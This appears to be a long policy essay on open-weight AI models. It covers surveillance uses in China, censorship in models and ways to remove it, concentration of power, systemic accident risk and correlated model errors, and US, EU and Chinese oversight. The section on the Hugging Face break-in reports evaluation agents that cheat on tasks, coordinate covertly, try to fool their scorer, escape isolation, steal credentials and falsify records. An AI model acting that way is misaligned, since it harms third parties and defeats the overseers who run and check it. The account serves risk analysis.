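### What a downloaded model adds

Open language models have since spread quickly through Chinese local government. They are free to download, so even a county police force can use a model it could never have trained itself. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek published R1, Hangzhou announced that its City Brain was using the model. The same month, police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said their DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. Many other local forces made similar announcements that year.

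The Chinese state would probably have got similar tools anyway. By October 2024, the contractor iFlyTek had supplied its own language model to 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts. Openness seems to have saved Chinese police time and money more than it gave them new powers.

DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly, so the Chinese government is paying for models that can monitor messages in these languages. Openness could make these models cheaper to build, because developers can start from a published model. New Zealand's Māori broadcaster benefits from open technology in much the same way, but Māori speakers control the recordings.

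Open models may matter more to people who want to avoid the developer's attention. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, used to help build a tool for monitoring social media. According to the group's sales material, the tool searched X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to join human rights demonstrations and passed the results to Chinese authorities. The code referred most often to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and to a program that runs such models locally.

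OpenAI banned the accounts under rules that "prohibit the use of AI for communications surveillance", according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). The ban did not affect any copy of Llama. OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone had used the tool. It saw the code only because somebody asked ChatGPT to fix it, and would not have seen it if the group had used an open model for that job too.

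Meta did not confirm that the tool used Llama. According to eWeek, it said that Llama would in any case have been one of many available models, including Chinese ones. That is a fair point about how much risk a single release adds, but every developer of open models can make the same excuse.

Holding back next year's best model would hardly affect a government that wants to read people's messages, because it can use models that have been public for years. Llama 3.1 8B, which was far from the best model of its time, can sort posts by topic and run on an ordinary computer. Hackers, by contrast, gain a lot from each improvement in models.

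Closed developers do stop some of this work. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, including some that authoritarian regimes used to control people. But its 2026 report of the same name notes that such groups may use different models at different stages, so those banned by one company can often turn to another.

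The same case shows how much the developer of a closed model can see. OpenAI knew what hours the group worked, which documents it had uploaded and what one member had written in an apparent annual performance review. If a journalist asks a closed model to summarise leaked documents, its developer can see similar details, and a government might then demand the records. The journalist can avoid this by running a small open model on a laptop.

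Dissidents in China have less to gain from open models. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that these models are unlikely to threaten the Communist Party's rule. Chinese platforms check users' identities, the models have political limits built into their weights, and the most capable ones can require hardware worth millions of dollars. A small model doesn't need such expensive hardware and can help someone write an appeal, but because platforms check identities, it can't help them post the appeal to millions of people unnoticed.

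### Political censorship inside open models

A government can also influence what a model tells people. China's national standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of test questions on forbidden topics and fewer than 5% of those on permitted ones. Developers must also remove forbidden material from the training data. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, so these rules affect people in other countries too.

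Ryan and colleagues tested this by showing models about 200 images, most of them on sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and asking what the images meant. On Alibaba's own international service, Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the requests with sensitive images. When an American company hosted the model, Qwen answered 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese (the script used in mainland China) and 65% in Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong).

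Much of the censorship therefore came from filters on Alibaba's service, and the rest probably came from the model's weights. The researchers could separate the two only because another company could host the model. Alibaba's filters also blocked some pictures of protests that had nothing to do with China, such as Black Lives Matter marches, while the American-hosted version described them all.

A chatbot can mislead users without refusing to answer. When shown a Falun Gong protest in London and asked about it in English, Baidu's Ernie described the Chinese government's persecution of the religious group. When asked in Simplified Chinese, it warned the user against "cults". *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rarely refused outright, but its final answers sometimes omitted sensitive points that appeared in its written reasoning. This happened most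 with questions about the government or calls for collective action.

CAISI measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's positions models repeated. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, repeated about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the problem. CAISI can also avoid the developer's filters by downloading a model, as it did with GLM-5.2, although that assessment did not cover censorship.

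Western models also avoid some political topics. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or omissions in models from all three, mostly suited to the developer's home audience. In the Australian test, ChatGPT described a portrait of former Chinese president Hu Jintao only as a man in formal clothes, probably because of its privacy rules. Users of a closed model can notice such gaps but can't change the weights.

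People can remove some of the censorship from an open model. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reduced one Qwen model's refusals on political questions from 92% to 24%, while the model still scored 99% on a test of safety against harmful requests. The start-up CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that the evidence showed they existed, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

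CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it designed the new one for financial work, so that model's training data may have contained little about politics. In a less reassuring result, *R1dacted* (2025) found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carried over, though imperfectly, to models trained on R1's answers. Stopping a model's refusals also can't restore facts that the developer removed from the training data. And most people use models as released, without retraining them.

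The method in *Refusal Steering* can add refusals on chosen subjects as well as remove them. A government that dislikes how an American open model describes its president could change the answers and offer the result to its citizens as a free national chatbot. The developer of a closed model could at least decline to make that change.

### When a few companies control AI

Elizabeth Seger led the 2023 paper that warned against releasing the most dangerous models, but she still sees a strong political case for openness. According to *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), she considers preventing "mass concentration of power" the clearest argument for open models.

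If most people get their information through three or four closed models, a government has to persuade or threaten only a few companies to change the answers people get. The companies could also change the answers for their own benefit, and outsiders would have to work out what had changed from the answers alone. With open models, people can keep an old version and compare it with the new one, and another company can offer a version without the change.

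Openness is only a partial answer, because a few companies would still own most of the chips and data centres. Publishing weights also doesn't reveal how an organisation uses a model. Shanghai's prosecutors added DeepSeek to their tools in 2025. Its weights are public, but a defendant can't learn from them what the prosecutors fed into the model or how much they relied on its answer.

Bostrom thought it desirable for outsiders to be able to supervise a project's plans and goals. A developer could allow this without releasing its model's weights, and such supervision would address concentrated power more directly than a release would. But outsiders would have to trust the developer to tell the truth, whereas they can test released weights themselves.

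### Rich autocracies, poorer autocracies and democracies

In a rich autocracy with its own AI industry, openness adds little to surveillance. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, Chinese police could still order the same models from them, but foreigners could no longer inspect the models or remove their censorship. Keeping models closed would therefore protect few people in China, and the evidence slightly favours openness.

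Poorer autocracies have long bought surveillance technology from abroad. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese face recognition companies, and their sources also list a "safe city" system that Huawei supplied to Laos in 2015. *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview with Fergus Ryan by the civil society alliance CIVICUS, warns that exports of Chinese control tools affect people far beyond China. Downloadable software does not provide the equipment, installation and maintenance that a camera network needs.

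A small model and access to people's messages are almost all a government needs to monitor them. Open models let poor governments do this cheaply and in their own languages, without a supplier that could cut them off. Local journalists can use the same models, but they don't have the telephone company's records or a police force. Openness probably does more harm than good to political freedom in these countries. The evidence is thin, though, since the best-documented tool of this kind came from China and may never have been used.

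The balance of benefits and harms from openness is better in democracies, where people can choose between models, journalists can work privately, and courts can stop some abuses by the police. Police could still use an open model to avoid a developer's rules against surveillance, just as armed forces can avoid its limits on weapons. But closed software doesn't guarantee fairness. American courts used COMPAS, a closed system that predicts whether someone will reoffend, and researchers found serious racial disparities in its assessments.

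The case for openness in democracies depends on courts and a press that can restrain the government. If an elected government later dismantled those checks, it would still have every open model it had downloaded.

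## Reliance on complex autonomous systems

AI can cause serious harm even without an attacker or an oppressive government. As companies and public services let AI systems act without waiting for a person, an ordinary fault could spread from one system to the next or affect many at once. Bostrom calls this systemic accident risk and cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* for the theory behind it.

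### Perrow's theory of accidents

Perrow developed his theory from the 1979 near-meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. He argued that two properties together make a technology prone to catastrophe. The first is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, where the output of one part feeds straight into the next, leaving little time to step in.

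Tight coupling and unexpected interactions are each manageable alone. A factory's production line is tightly coupled, because one stopped machine soon halts the others, but everyone can see which machine stopped. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but a lecture that starts late has little effect on the rest. In a system with both properties, small faults can combine and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares this to a pile of sand, where one more grain, no different from the rest, can start an avalanche.

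Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they would eventually happen even if everybody did their job well. He also thought extra safety devices helped less than people hoped, because they add new interactions and can make operators overconfident.

Other researchers disagreed after studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and firefighting, where people do dangerous work for years with very few disasters. They concluded that good organisation can prevent most accidents. Staff in these organisations report small faults early and let the person who knows most take charge, whatever their rank. But Min and Borch point out in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (2022) that most of these organisations are public bodies that rarely face competition. AI companies do face competition, so they have more reason to hurry.

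### The Flash Crash

Financial markets had the kind of automation that worried Perrow long before chatbots. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. CFTC and SEC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), from the two American market regulators, reconstructed what happened:

1. At 2:32 in the afternoon, an investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
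2. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them again. Their programs began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
3. The seller's program set its pace by volume, so all this trading allowed it to sell faster. Futures prices fell, and traders who bought the cheap futures sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.
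4. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved so sharply. With few buyers left, some shares sold for a cent.
5. The futures exchange halted trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and by 3:00 most shares were back near their normal value.

At its lowest point, the market had lost about $1 trillion. The programs had mostly done what their owners intended, and even the safety measures contributed to the crash. A firm that paused its trading protected itself but left the market with one fewer buyer. Min and Borch, who interviewed 189 people in the industry, conclude that careful practices inside each firm can sometimes make the whole market less stable. Hospitals could have the same problem if one alarm led them all to switch off their AI systems and go back to paper at the same time. The five-second halt is more encouraging, since even a short delay loosened the coupling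 enough to stop the fall.

The crash may not have been a pure accident. American prosecutors later charged a British trader with manipulating the futures market that day, and one regulator held him at least partly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers. But a single trader could do so much damage only because the market was already fragile.

Openness had little to do with the crash. Trading firms keep their programs secret, and the programs could cause a crash by reacting to the same prices, without sharing any code. Open models matter more for the other kind of systemic accident, where many systems fail together because they have the same flaw.

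### One flaw in many products

Developers have built more than 170,000 variants on Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open models underlie many products, an unnoticed bias or weakness in one of them can make all the products fail in related ways. A company can also add a fault accidentally, because fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its original safety training.

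Even after someone fixes the flaw, the fix protects only the products whose companies install it. Suppose 1,000 products use the same open model, and each month companies install the fix in 30% of the products that still have the flaw. About 118 products would still have it after six months, and about 14 after a year. If the products used a closed model instead, its developer could fix all 1,000 in a day.

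Slow updates also have an advantage, because an update can introduce a fault. When OpenAI's update made GPT-4o flatter its users, customers had no say in when they got it. If the open model's developer published a faulty update, only about 300 of the 1,000 products would have it after a month, and the owners of the rest might hear about the problem before installing it. Open models may therefore be safer when an update introduces a fault, although closed models are safer when it fixes one.

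### Why failing together is worse

The average number of failures can stay the same while the worst year becomes much worse. Suppose 100 firms each rely on an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing seriously in any year. On average, one firm a year has a serious failure, whether or not the failures are related.

If the failures are independent, so that one doesn't make another more likely, the chance of ten or more in the same year is about 1 in 13 million. If all the systems share one flaw, most years pass without any failure, but each year there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. The firms might also split equally among five models that fail independently of one another.

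| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Chance of ten or more failures | Chance that all 100 fail | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent systems | 1 | 1 in 13 million | practically zero | 2 |
| Five models, 20 firms each | 1 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion | 21 |
| One shared model | 1 | 1% | 1% | 100 |

The last column assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so ten failures in the same year do a hundred times as much harm as one. The rule is invented, but it is realistic that harm grows faster than the number of failures. When one hospital's systems fail, ambulances can go to another, unless every hospital nearby has the same problem.

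On this assumption, a shared model would have to be about fifty times less likely to fail than the separate systems to do as little harm. If harm simply adds up, any improvement in reliability makes the shared model better. Sharing is therefore much easier to defend for a tool that writes advertisements than for one that runs a power grid.

Using five models instead of one makes it more likely that some group of firms fails in a given year, but it almost rules out a total collapse. That benefit depends on the five models failing for different reasons.

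### Research on monoculture

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when everyone who makes a certain kind of decision uses the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two companies each hire one person, and chance decides which company chooses first. Each can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both companies the same ranking. For some levels of accuracy, each company does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it. Yet the people they hire are worse on average than if both had relied on their own staff.

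This happens because the company that chooses second gets only the algorithm's runner-up, whereas a separate ranking would have given it a second opinion. When two equally good rankings disagree about the best candidate, each one's first choice is usually better than its second. The benefit of a second opinion can therefore outweigh a small gain in accuracy.

Later work suggests the danger is limited, at least in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated how large the loss could be in a similar job market and concluded that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare".

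Raghavan also co-wrote a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan respond to the fear that one shared algorithm could shut people out of work altogether. With 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people go without a job however the companies choose, so sharing an algorithm may change who those ten are but not how many. They also think discrimination may be easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in the combined results of many. They accept that several algorithms together can use more information than one, but reply that companies could combine them into a single better one, if that is practical.

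The argument about finding faults applies to accidents too. If 100 firms share a model, any one of them may discover a flaw that threatens them all, and engineers have to work out only one fix. The argument about jobs doesn't apply, because there is no set number of hospitals or power stations that can fail in a year.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A firm that buys a second model as a precaution may get less protection than it expects. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. They excluded other questions because two good models will agree on many right answers.

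On one set of tests with 71 models, pairs of models agreed on about 60% of these questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On another set, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. As AI improves, models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

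Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75 to the 20th power). With the language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor match for the job, so some of the shared rejections were correct.

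A formula from forecasting estimates how many independent opinions a group of models provides. If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the group is equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten such agents were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

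Switching companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three closed models from competing companies, on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so by the same formula the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.2, three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

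These results probably overstate the danger somewhat. A surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and some test questions are faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one answer was right. Also, models choosing the same wrong answer on a test doesn't show that they would break down on the same day.

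But the results are a reason to rely less on a common safety measure, in which one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models because it marks their wrong answers as right when it makes the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that systems with several layers of protection are reliable only if the layers fail under different conditions.

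### When a few closed providers fail

Closed models create concentration too. Everyone who uses the same version of a closed model shares its flaws and depends on the developer's computers. If the service goes down, every product that relies on it stops working unless the product's owner has an alternative. The developer can also retire a version or close an account, and the customer has no copy to fall back on. Even the Pentagon, with its money and staff, needed months to replace most of what it used from Anthropic. A small company that lost its only supplier overnight could be in much more trouble.

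Most users of large open models also rent computers, and those can fail too. But several companies may host the same open model, as they did with DeepSeek-V3, so a customer whose host goes down can switch to another. This spreads the risk of an outage better, but it does not remove the risk of a shared flaw, and the best open models come mostly from a few Chinese companies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

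The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example of what autonomous systems can do by accident. The agents responsible belonged to OpenAI, a developer of closed models, which was testing them on its own computers, so open release played no part.

OpenAI (2026) measured how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals and left out the filters that its customers' requests pass through. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal store called Artifactory.

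*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed other agents' activity in Artifactory, which all the agents shared, and one agent created folders there that served as a message board.

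About 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they assumed the scoring program would check their records and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI had not built such a check. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

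The agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they then got into the company's systems through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its machines. They stole passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of computers over a weekend. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached some internal datasets but had not tampered with the public models.

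The incident fits the first half of Perrow's theory closely. A tool for installing software became a means of communication, and a mistake in a few test questions led to an attack on another company, a connection hardly anyone would have anticipated. The isolation meant to keep the agents safe failed because they all shared one component.

The coupling was looser than in the Flash Crash, because the agents were active for days and people had time to intervene. Both companies' security teams noticed unusual activity, but its scale made it hard to understand. OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions, while Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scoring. The three investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the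 agents' records they examined contained small falsifications by the agents themselves.

After the accident, OpenAI could shut down the experimental model and block access to it. A company that had the same accident with a downloaded model could stop its own agents, but nobody could withdraw the model from others who might repeat the mistake. Openness did not cause this accident, but it could make it harder to stop such accidents from recurring.

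### Whether openness adds to the risk

Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes systemic risk worse than keeping them closed. Their framework, which the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Zhipu published in 2026, therefore leaves out systemic risk, though it lists the spread of flaws as an accident risk of open models. They promise to add systemic risk if such evidence appears.

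Part of the disagreement may be about terminology. Bengio and colleagues, whose report the framework often cites, use "systemic risks" for effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. A flaw that makes many products fail at once is a systemic accident in Perrow's sense, even if a report classifies it differently. The framework also warns that failures could cascade if someone builds a modified open model into a critical system, where changes are hard to track.

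Zhipu publishes open models and gains if people consider them safe, but the research gives its position some support. Closed models from competing companies make very similar mistakes, and the most striking accident so far involved a closed developer. Still, the studies of shared errors compared test answers, not accidents in products built on open and closed models, so they can't show that openness is harmless. The best-supported view is that openness changes how risk is concentrated, though whether it increases total risk is unknown. Fixes are slower, but there are fewer companies whose outage can stop everyone.

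### Finding faults and keeping systems running

Bostrom hoped that better data analysis would help people find and reduce systemic risks. At Hugging Face, for example, an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts first connected the signs of a break-in. Staff then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days.

Openness mattered for the second step because the closed models had blocked requests containing real attack commands. Hugging Face ran the open GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It now advises others to have a capable model tested and ready before an emergency. A company that has just lost access to its usual model is poorly placed to start looking for another, though the advice also suits Hugging Face's business, which depends on open models.

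Outside inspection can also reveal which systems are likely to fail together. Kim and colleagues knew the size and architecture of the open models they studied, so they could test whether these explained the shared errors, but they often lacked this information for closed models. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, yet the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. A bank that bought both as a precaution might have had almost no protection and no way to find out why.

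A monitoring system can fail in the same way. If a hospital builds both its diagnostic tool and the program that checks it on the same open model, the checker may miss the mistakes it is there to catch. Perrow's warning about safety devices also applies, since each checker is another part that can interact with the rest.

Keeping a local copy of an open model is the simplest protection against an outage. Suppose a hospital relies on a closed service that is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and keeps an open model on its own computers as a backup. If the backup is down 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will be down at the same time for only about four hours a year. The backup can be less capable than the main model, as long as it can do the most urgent work.

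The calculation is wrong if one event, such as a power cut at the hospital, can stop both the main system and the backup. It is also wrong if nobody has used the backup for a year and it no longer connects to the patient records. A hospital can discover the lost connection by switching to the backup for an hour on an ordinary day.

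## How governments can monitor open AI and when to act

Bostrom asked policy makers to keep monitoring the areas of concern, but he did not specify what to measure or how to respond to the results. Monitoring affects policy only if officials decide in advance what to measure, who will measure it, and what result would change the rules, because otherwise they can always delay a decision by asking for another year of evidence.

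### The American plan of 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, made the most detailed official attempt to settle these points. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked it to weigh the risks and benefits of downloadable models. In July 2024, it advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the models then available (NTIA, 2024). It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It also thought a ban would make evidence harder to collect, since researchers would have fewer models to study.

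NTIA wanted the government to keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would choose indicators to track, a threshold for each indicator, and measures to consider once the indicator reached that threshold.

NTIA's sample plan covers the risk that someone builds a weapon with a model's help. Officials would track how much education the person would still need, from a doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to get. If the work still required an advanced degree and heavily regulated materials, the government would do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could do it with materials that anyone may legally buy from a specialist supplier, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average adult could do it even with heavily regulated materials, the plan's only remaining option would be to restrict the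 models. The plan is an illustration, and NTIA left the real thresholds to experts on each risk.

Under the plan, the model is only one of the things a government can restrict. NTIA thought other measures would often be more effective than restricting the model, such as better filters for fraudulent emails or tighter control of dangerous materials.

Officials would also measure the "policymaking runway", the time between the first closed model with a new ability and the first open model with it. They would test the best closed models to forecast what open models would soon be able to do, and decide on any restrictions before open models catch up. AISI, for example, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking.

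NTIA warned against relying on a model's size. Biden's order had defined the models of concern partly as those with tens of billions of parameters. About six months later, Meta released an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests.

NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. President Trump then revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his own order (Federal Register, 2025) told officials to review every action taken under the old one. *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Action Plan that the White House released six months later. The plan encouraged open-weight models and called for an "AI evaluations ecosystem", according to the law firm Paul Hastings.

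Parts of NTIA's advice therefore survived the change of government. Officials still support open models and collect evidence about them. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in the month the company released it. But the government has not published what test results would lead it to try to stop a release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence is close to changing policy.

### The value of waiting

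Nobody can recall a published model the way a manufacturer recalls faulty cars, so evidence gathered after release can only help people defend themselves or change the decision about the next model. Tests can affect the release itself only if they come first, which makes users wait for the model.

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 units a year for N years from today, but would also have a 10% chance of causing a loss of 150 units. A year of testing would reveal whether it is dangerous, and the developer would then publish it only if it was safe.

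- Releasing it now is worth 10N − 15, because the expected loss is 10% of 150.
- Waiting is worth 9(N − 1), which is a 90% chance of getting 10 units a year for one year fewer.

| Years of use (N) | Release now | Test for a year first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 27 |
| 6 | 45 | 45 |
| 8 | 65 | 63 |

Waiting is better if the model will be useful for less than six years. With four years of use, releasing it now has an expected value of 25, but waiting is still the better choice. A positive expected value is therefore not enough to justify releasing a model today.

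Open models go out of date much faster than that. Meta's Llama lost its whole share of one group of platforms in about seven months. A year of testing would use up most of such a model's useful life, so testing speed matters a great deal. For a model with one year of use left, a year-long test would be worth nothing, an equally reliable one-month test would be worth 8.25 units, and releasing the model untested would be worth −5.

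Whether a test is worth waiting for also depends on its accuracy. Suppose it misses half of the dangerous models. On these numbers, if the test takes a year, it is not worth waiting for, however long the model stays useful. If it takes a month, it is worth waiting for unless the model will be useful for more than about 13 years. Governments should therefore prefer the quicker of two equally imperfect tests.

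Developers can reply that waiting prevents little if a similar model is already public. Suppose attackers could already use an existing model to cause 120 of the 150 units of loss. The new release would then add only 30 units, or 3 in expectation. Releasing now would be worth 10N − 3, which is always more than waiting.

That calculation leaves the benefits at 10 units a year, but the existing model probably already provides most of them. If the new model adds only 2 units a year, the benefit and the loss are both a fifth as large, and waiting is again better for any model that stays useful for less than six years. The reply works best for a release that adds much more benefit than danger, such as a model that is far better at Swahili but no better at hacking.

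Testing matters most for the first published model with a given dangerous ability, because every later developer can point to that release. But delaying a release to test it achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime. A common rule would prevent this if it covered all the leading developers. If it can't cover them all, defenders still benefit from any warning they get.

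### Government testing in practice

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment reporting that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reported.

Neither government could have ordered a company in Beijing to wait. The results might not have justified such an order, since Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models. But more worrying results would have come just as late, and they would not have given either government the legal power to make the company wait.

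The testers also had limited access to the model. Because of how Moonshot hosted it, they could run only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks. AISI had planned to compare Kimi K3 with other models on its usual tests once the weights were public, too late for the results to affect the release. The testers could have evaluated the model much better with a private copy of the weights a month before the release.

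Tests after a release still help defenders learn what attackers can now do. It is harder to find out what attackers are actually doing. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs:

- People misuse closed models in ways their developers can see, and others may be doing the same with open ones.
- Websites that share models host modified versions, which researchers can download and test.
- Companies can warn each other about incidents.

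Developers can also build a hidden "fingerprint" into a model so that investigators can trace altered copies back to it. Tse and colleagues caution that these fingerprints are harder to preserve in open models and that this kind of monitoring is still underdeveloped.

### The White House framework

In 2026, the United States began to set a formal threshold, but only for hacking. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The order did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according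 to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

The White House's AI vetting framework would exempt open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it who are cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). It would focus on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The exemption is uncertain because the government had not published the framework by mid-October. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), nobody outside knows which models the framework covers or whether companies may still share their models with other governments.

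NTIA's idea of a runway partly justifies such an exemption. If open models trail closed ones by several months, tests of closed models already give warning of what open models will be able to do. Testing open models as well would burden American developers, while their Chinese competitors could ignore a voluntary American scheme.

But a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it before the open model arrives, and the reported plan wouldn't require anyone to make a decision at that point. The framework would also examine only models whose developers can still correct a mistake, which leaves out open models. If officials can test only a few models, an open model close to the threshold should be one of them.

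Classified tests are harder to cheat on because developers can't train their models on the questions. But secrecy also means that a company about to publish its weights can't check whether its model would pass, and outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible. The government could keep only the test questions secret and publish the level of ability that worries it, such as completing a certain kind of network attack without help.

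### The EU AI Act

European law places lighter duties on developers of open models, except for the most capable models. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act exempts open-source developers from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. Kimi K3's licence requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, so its developer probably doesn't qualify.

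The exemption does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add other models it judges equally capable. Developers of these models must test them (including by simulating attacks), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

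The Act therefore comes closer than the American framework to treating open and closed models alike when the risks are greatest. But its initial test, based on the computing used in training, has the same weakness that NTIA identified in parameter counts. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers may get a very capable model with much less computing, and the Commission would then have to notice the model and designate it individually.

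Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine one that refuses. Recalling an open model achieves very little, although European companies could stop offering it to their customers. Threatening a fine before release is more useful, at least against developers that want to keep their European customers.

### China's proposed export controls

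China's decisions matter most for open models, because Chinese companies publish most of the best ones. On 16 October 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The targets include the highest-ranked general models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of AI agents that serve defence or central government work, and of core models trained on the country's most sensitive data. A Chinese researcher told Global Times that exporting less critical but still "important" models would require permission.

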